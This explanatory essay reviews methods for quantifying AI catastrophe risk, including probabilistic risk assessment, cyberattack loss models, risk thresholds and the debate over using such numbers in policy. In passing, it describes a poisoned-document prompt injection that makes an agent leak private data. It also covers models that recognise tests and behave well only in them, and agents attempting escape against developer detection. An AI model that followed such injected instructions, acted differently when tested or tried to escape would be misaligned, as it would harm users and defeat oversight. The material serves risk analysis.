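Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, keep the overall plan of a PRA but change how it starts. A reactor analyst begins with events that disturb the plant. Their assessor begins with a taxonomy of the AI system and its surroundings, which has four top categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry or computer security
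- affordances, meaning the access and tools the system has, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm.

Each category branches through four more levels, down to individual hazards. The assessor takes one item at a time and imagines it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For planning ability, the assessor looks for harms that would become possible if only planning improved. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis.

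The assessor also looks for two types of failure. A system can fail at something people want, as when it gives a wrong diagnosis, or succeed at something they don't want, as when it finds a way past a security control. The most worrying cases may combine the two, as with a system that plans well but doesn't notice the side effects of its plans.

Finally, the assessor considers combinations, because skill at reasoning, knowledge of security flaws and privileged access to a network may each be fairly harmless alone but dangerous together. Nobody can check every combination, since a list of 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend starting from known or imagined threats.

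### From pathways to risk levels

The assessor next traces how each hazard could lead to harm, working either forwards from a feature of the system, as in an event tree, or backwards from a disaster, as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. When the agent later retrieves that document while answering a routine question, it sends private data to the attacker.

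To estimate the likelihood of such a pathway, the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented values of 10%, 2% and 5% gives 1 in 10,000. If each value could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be from 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370. For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for a band instead of a precise number. Their scale has nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to less than one in a trillion at the bottom. The assessor sets the period that the probability covers at the start. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage.

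A table then converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary shows the highest risk level for each part of the taxonomy, whereas a reactor PRA adds up the frequencies of all its accident sequences. The difference is large when there are many pathways. Twenty independent pathways with a 1 in 1,000 chance each give a total of about 2%, but the summary would show the same level as for a single pathway. A second output counts the scenarios at each level, so a reader could try to add them up, but some pathways might be counted twice because the taxonomy deliberately allows categories to overlap.

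When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method takes the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk. This rule is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it means that a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system. The results are therefore better for finding neglected dangers than for calculating a rate per developer-year. The tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing when the paper appeared.

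### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

A more quantitative approach covers a narrower subject. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 20 authors did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model has the same four factors:

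expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the four factors to 60 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the expected loss triples to $30 million a year, although no single factor rises by more than 60%.

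The model calculates an attack's probability of success from a chain of steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attacker may have to get into a network, run malicious software, gain higher privileges and move to other machines. The model treats every included step as necessary and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the success of the step before. Small improvements at every step can therefore greatly increase the overall probability. For example, raising the probability of each of five steps from 60% to 75% raises the attack's probability of success from 8% to 24%.

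The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, mostly from data gathered before criminals used AI widely. It then linked the factors to two benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Experts estimated each factor's value if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

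Murray and colleagues rejected most of the other benchmarks they examined, many of which use multiple-choice questions. But neither of the tests they chose measures social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, which is central to phishing. For attack steps that rely on this skill, they assume that progress on hacking puzzles gives some indication of progress in deception.

### The experts and their estimates

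The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies by moderately skilled criminals. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. For each, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the probability that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

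The nine experts' confidence did not reliably indicate how closely they agreed with the group. An expert whose estimate is far from the average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the experts. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

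For the other eight models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different specialists in place of the human experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. Comparing a language model with nine volunteers doesn't test either against real attacks, so nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

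To combine the estimates, the team used repeated random draws, as in a reactor PRA, but took all the values in each draw from one expert. This preserves the tendency of a pessimist to be pessimistic throughout. For quantities, the team used a distribution with a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b, whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The upper limit strongly affects the mean. If an expert gives a lower limit of 10, a most likely value of 20 and an upper limit of 300, the mean is 65, more than three times the most likely value. If another expert gives 10, 25 and 60, the mean is 28, although the most likely value is higher.

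This effect helps to explain why two of the nine models, those of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies, showed less risk with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The other seven showed more. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean even where they expected little change. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both causes, so the apparent fall in risk is weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

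The output is an expected loss in dollars per year, and the team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Converting it into a probability of catastrophe would be difficult, because the spread in the results reflects uncertainty about average losses, whereas a catastrophe rate depends on how much losses vary between attacks. If one attack succeeds each year and 1 in 10,000 successful attacks costs more than $1 billion, the catastrophe rate is 1 in 10,000 per year, but it rises to 1 in 100 per year if the share is 1 in 100. The correct share cannot be worked out from the average loss in ordinary attacks.

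### How the problem differs from a reactor

Engineers can pool thousands of pump failures to estimate a failure rate because they also know how often pumps were supposed to start. Cyberattacks have the best records of any serious AI hazard, but those records lack a comparable count of attempts. Criminals publicise their successes, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and failed attempts mostly leave no public trace. The data also age quickly. The ransomware group Clop used to both encrypt and steal victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, so an old estimate of its methods would be wrong. For a loss of human control over AI, there are no cases to pool.

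Independent safeguards are also harder to find. Suppose a developer runs five tests, and each misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, a dangerous model passes all five once in 100,000 cases. But *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test. If one dangerous model in 20 recognises all five tests and behaves well in them, the chance that a dangerous model passes is about 5%, or 5,000 times as high. This is common-cause failure again, but here the shared cause is the model's own ability to recognise tests, which may grow with each generation.

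The list of accident sequences is also less complete for AI than for reactors. The CANDU 6 analysts grouped the starting events for one reactor design into 47 kinds. Such lists have missed important accidents, but the plant's pipes and cables limit what can happen. A general-purpose AI model can be involved in almost any activity that uses a computer. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way it could cause harm, and they present their taxonomy as a way to sample the possibilities. An estimate from such a sample could be too low by an unknown amount.

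Perhaps the deepest difference is that an attacker, unlike a failing pump, looks for the weakest point in a system. Suppose there are three ways into a network, with success rates of 1%, 1% and 20%. An attacker who chooses at random succeeds about 7% of the time, while one who knows the network takes the third route and succeeds 20% of the time. If the defender closes that route completely, the informed attacker switches to another and still succeeds 1% of the time. In a reactor model, removing one accident sequence subtracts its whole frequency, because the other sequences don't become more common in response.

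Murray and colleagues allow for some of this behaviour. Besides the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, their models have a CHOICE gate for cases where the attacker can try only one of several techniques. The gate still needs a probability for each choice, and those probabilities will change as attackers respond to new defences. A capable AI agent raises the same problem without any human attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running and find ways to fail that its designers had not considered.

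### From one attempt to many

A developer may run millions of copies of a model, so even a small risk per copy could matter. Clymer and colleagues suggest dividing the system of models, software and staff into subsystems. The developer first specifies the unacceptable outcomes, such as theft of the model, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then assesses what each subsystem could do alone and what several could do together.

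For each subsystem, the developer can argue that the model cannot cause the outcome, that controls would stop it, that the model would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the closest to ordinary testing. A team designs tasks that are easier than the catastrophe but necessary for it, trains the model to do them, and shows that it still fails. If the argument is sound, it gives a low probability of catastrophe without any accident record.

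It is tempting to extend the risk from one attempt to n attempts with the formula for a fleet of reactors, 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 1,000, catastrophe is almost certain. But the formula assumes that nothing changes after a failed attempt, and a developer that catches an agent trying to escape will probably stop it and change the safeguards. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that it fails and the developer notices. If the developer then prevents all further attempts,

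P(success at some point) = s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)^n]

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s), and the developer has a 20% chance (d) of noticing each failed attempt and preventing further ones. The probability that one of 1,000 sequential attempts succeeds is then 4.8%, compared with nearly 100% if the developer notices none. If d is only 1%, the probability is 50%. The ability to notice a failed attempt and respond can therefore matter more than the number of copies.

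The response helps only if the developer has time to learn from the first failure, which it would not have if a thousand copies acted at the same moment. On the other hand, identical copies may all fail at the task for the same reason. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether the model can do the task at all, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds by trying the same thing is still about 1%.

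Attackers learn as well. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and doubles after each failure, five attempts give a 28% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% at a constant rate. An analyst who uses the fleet formula for AI has to justify the assumption that neither side adapts. That assumption is plausible for a few hours of automated attacks but not for a year.

### Converting a scenario to developer-years

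Some forecasts start with a probability for a whole period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of competing companies and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if three companies race through an 18-month "takeoff". The takeoff starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as a scenario input, not a finding.

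To convert it, the analyst first needs the cumulative hazard H, the expected number of catastrophes if the rate applied throughout. Under the Poisson model, P = 1 − e^(−H), so

H = −ln(1 − 0.75) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Three companies working for 18 months make 4.5 developer-years. If the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%, the constant rate is −ln(0.25)/4.5, or about 0.31 per developer-year, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe in a single developer-year. Dividing 75% by 4.5 understates that chance at 17%, which compounds to only 56% over 4.5 developer-years.

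Gan assumes that the hazard rises steeply over the period being averaged, with three-quarters of it falling in the last three months, when the models are most capable. The table converts this case and the paper's other cases to the same unit.

| Case in Gan's model, with three companies | Chance of catastrophe | Hazard per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, all 18 months | 75% | 0.31 |
| Full speed, first 15 months | 29% | 0.09 |
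| Full speed, last 3 months, if no catastrophe has happened yet | 65% | 1.39 |
| Full speed, lower assumption | 25% | 0.06 |
| A common rule that stretches the takeoff to 69 months | 4.1% | 0.002 |

The catastrophe rate in the last three months is 15 times the earlier rate. Even in this very dangerous scenario, the companies would get through the first 15 months without a catastrophe 71% of the time. An analyst who relied on that record would badly underestimate the risk that followed.

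The table also shows that the hazard per developer-year can change by a different factor from the total hazard. Under the common rule, the hazard per developer-year falls about 127-fold, but the cumulative hazard of the takeoff falls only 33-fold, because the slower takeoff contains nearly four times as many developer-years. The rate also depends on the number of companies. If six companies shared the same total hazard, the rate at full speed would halve to 0.15 per developer-year, but the world would be no safer.

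Gan's model suggests that no single unit fits because the hazard has two parts. One is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates each month. The other is the danger of training a stronger model, which accumulates with each gain in capability. The first is best measured per developer-year and the second per training run. A pause in capability research stops only the second from accumulating, while safety research continues to reduce both. Gan assumes that each contributes half of the total hazard when capability research runs at full speed.

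The figure of 0.31 applies to a future takeoff and is not a forecast for today's companies. A different judgement about the 75% would change it in proportion to the hazard. The conversion is useful mainly for checking whether two people who quote risks over different periods really disagree.

### Numerical thresholds

Even a good estimate needs a limit to compare it with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, like the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. A capability threshold sets the level of capability at which a model's developer must add safeguards.

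They argue that risk thresholds express what people actually care about. A company that sets a limit in advance has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also compare hazards, spend its safety budget where the money reduces risk most, and replace a safeguard with a better one. A capability threshold has these advantages only if someone has worked out how much risk the capability brings.

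They also raise serious objections. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and the same model can do both harm and good in many fields. Setting a limit also requires deciding how much harm to accept in return for benefits. A company that must keep its estimate below a limit has a reason to produce a low one. If the estimate is the product of three uncertain factors, halving each would cut the result to an eighth, and an outsider might find each change defensible.

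Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit for a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 per year, attackers make 20 serious attempts a year, and one success in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe. The success rate s must then satisfy

20 × s × 0.001 ≤ 0.0001, so s ≤ 0.5%.

The capability threshold is the benchmark result at which experts expect attackers to reach that success rate. If the share of successes that become catastrophes could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the permitted success rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. This uncertainty is a good reason for the advice that risk thresholds should inform such decisions but not settle them alone.

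Wasil and colleagues offer purely illustrative limits, including 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't give a period or a unit, and the risk each limit allows depends heavily on both. At 1 in 100,000 per developer-year, six companies would have a 0.06% chance of causing the event in a decade. At 1 in 100,000 per training run, with 100 runs a year, the chance over a decade would be 1%. Gan's scenario would exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per developer-year about 31,000-fold.

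AI developers have mostly described risk in words rather than numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several measure risk relative to competitors, so the standard could fall if every company became less careful. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet.

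The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure how closely the policies match a framework that SaferAI helped develop, and most of the assessors worked at SaferAI, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what a policy should contain. The scores also cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The finding about tolerances depends less on the scoring, because a reader can check whether a policy contains a number.

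### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say a probability can be based on a record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers have much of the theory needed to predict asteroid impacts. For an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation, they think only judgement is available, and that expressing it as a number doesn't make it more trustworthy.

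A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare catastrophes, because someone could overstate such probabilities 10,000-fold and still look like an excellent forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose true probability is 1 in a million. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 such questions, all without the event, to show that 1% was too high. A common scoring method, which squares the error, would deduct only 0.0001 for each of them.

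Their objection is strongest against a single probability for the whole future. Wasil and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10% to 25%. If no model supports such a figure, other people can test only the speaker's judgement. The 75% in Gan's scenario has the same weakness, and the equations that follow from it do not remove that weakness.

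One reply is that people who refuse to use numbers still have to judge the risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. A regulator who allows a model's release has also accepted some level of risk. But this is a better argument for stating the reasons for a decision than for any particular probability, and a regulator could base those reasons on capabilities or on failed safety tests.

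Murray and colleagues have a better answer, which is that numbers show where people disagree. Their human and simulated experts gave similar chances of success for each step of a ransomware attack but differed mainly on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. An argument about one overall probability would not have identified those quantities. Researchers can collect data on them, although the current data are incomplete.

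The two sides are closer on policy than their conclusions suggest, since Koessler and colleagues also say that nobody can yet rely on risk estimates to make these decisions. They differ on whether companies should start producing estimates anyway. The case for starting is good for hazards with frequent smaller events, such as cyberattacks, because each year's attacks provide data for correcting the risk model. A risk model for loss of control, which has never happened, can still show which assumption matters most. But if a regulator made the model's total risk estimate a condition for releasing an AI model, the outcome would depend mostly on which experts were chosen.
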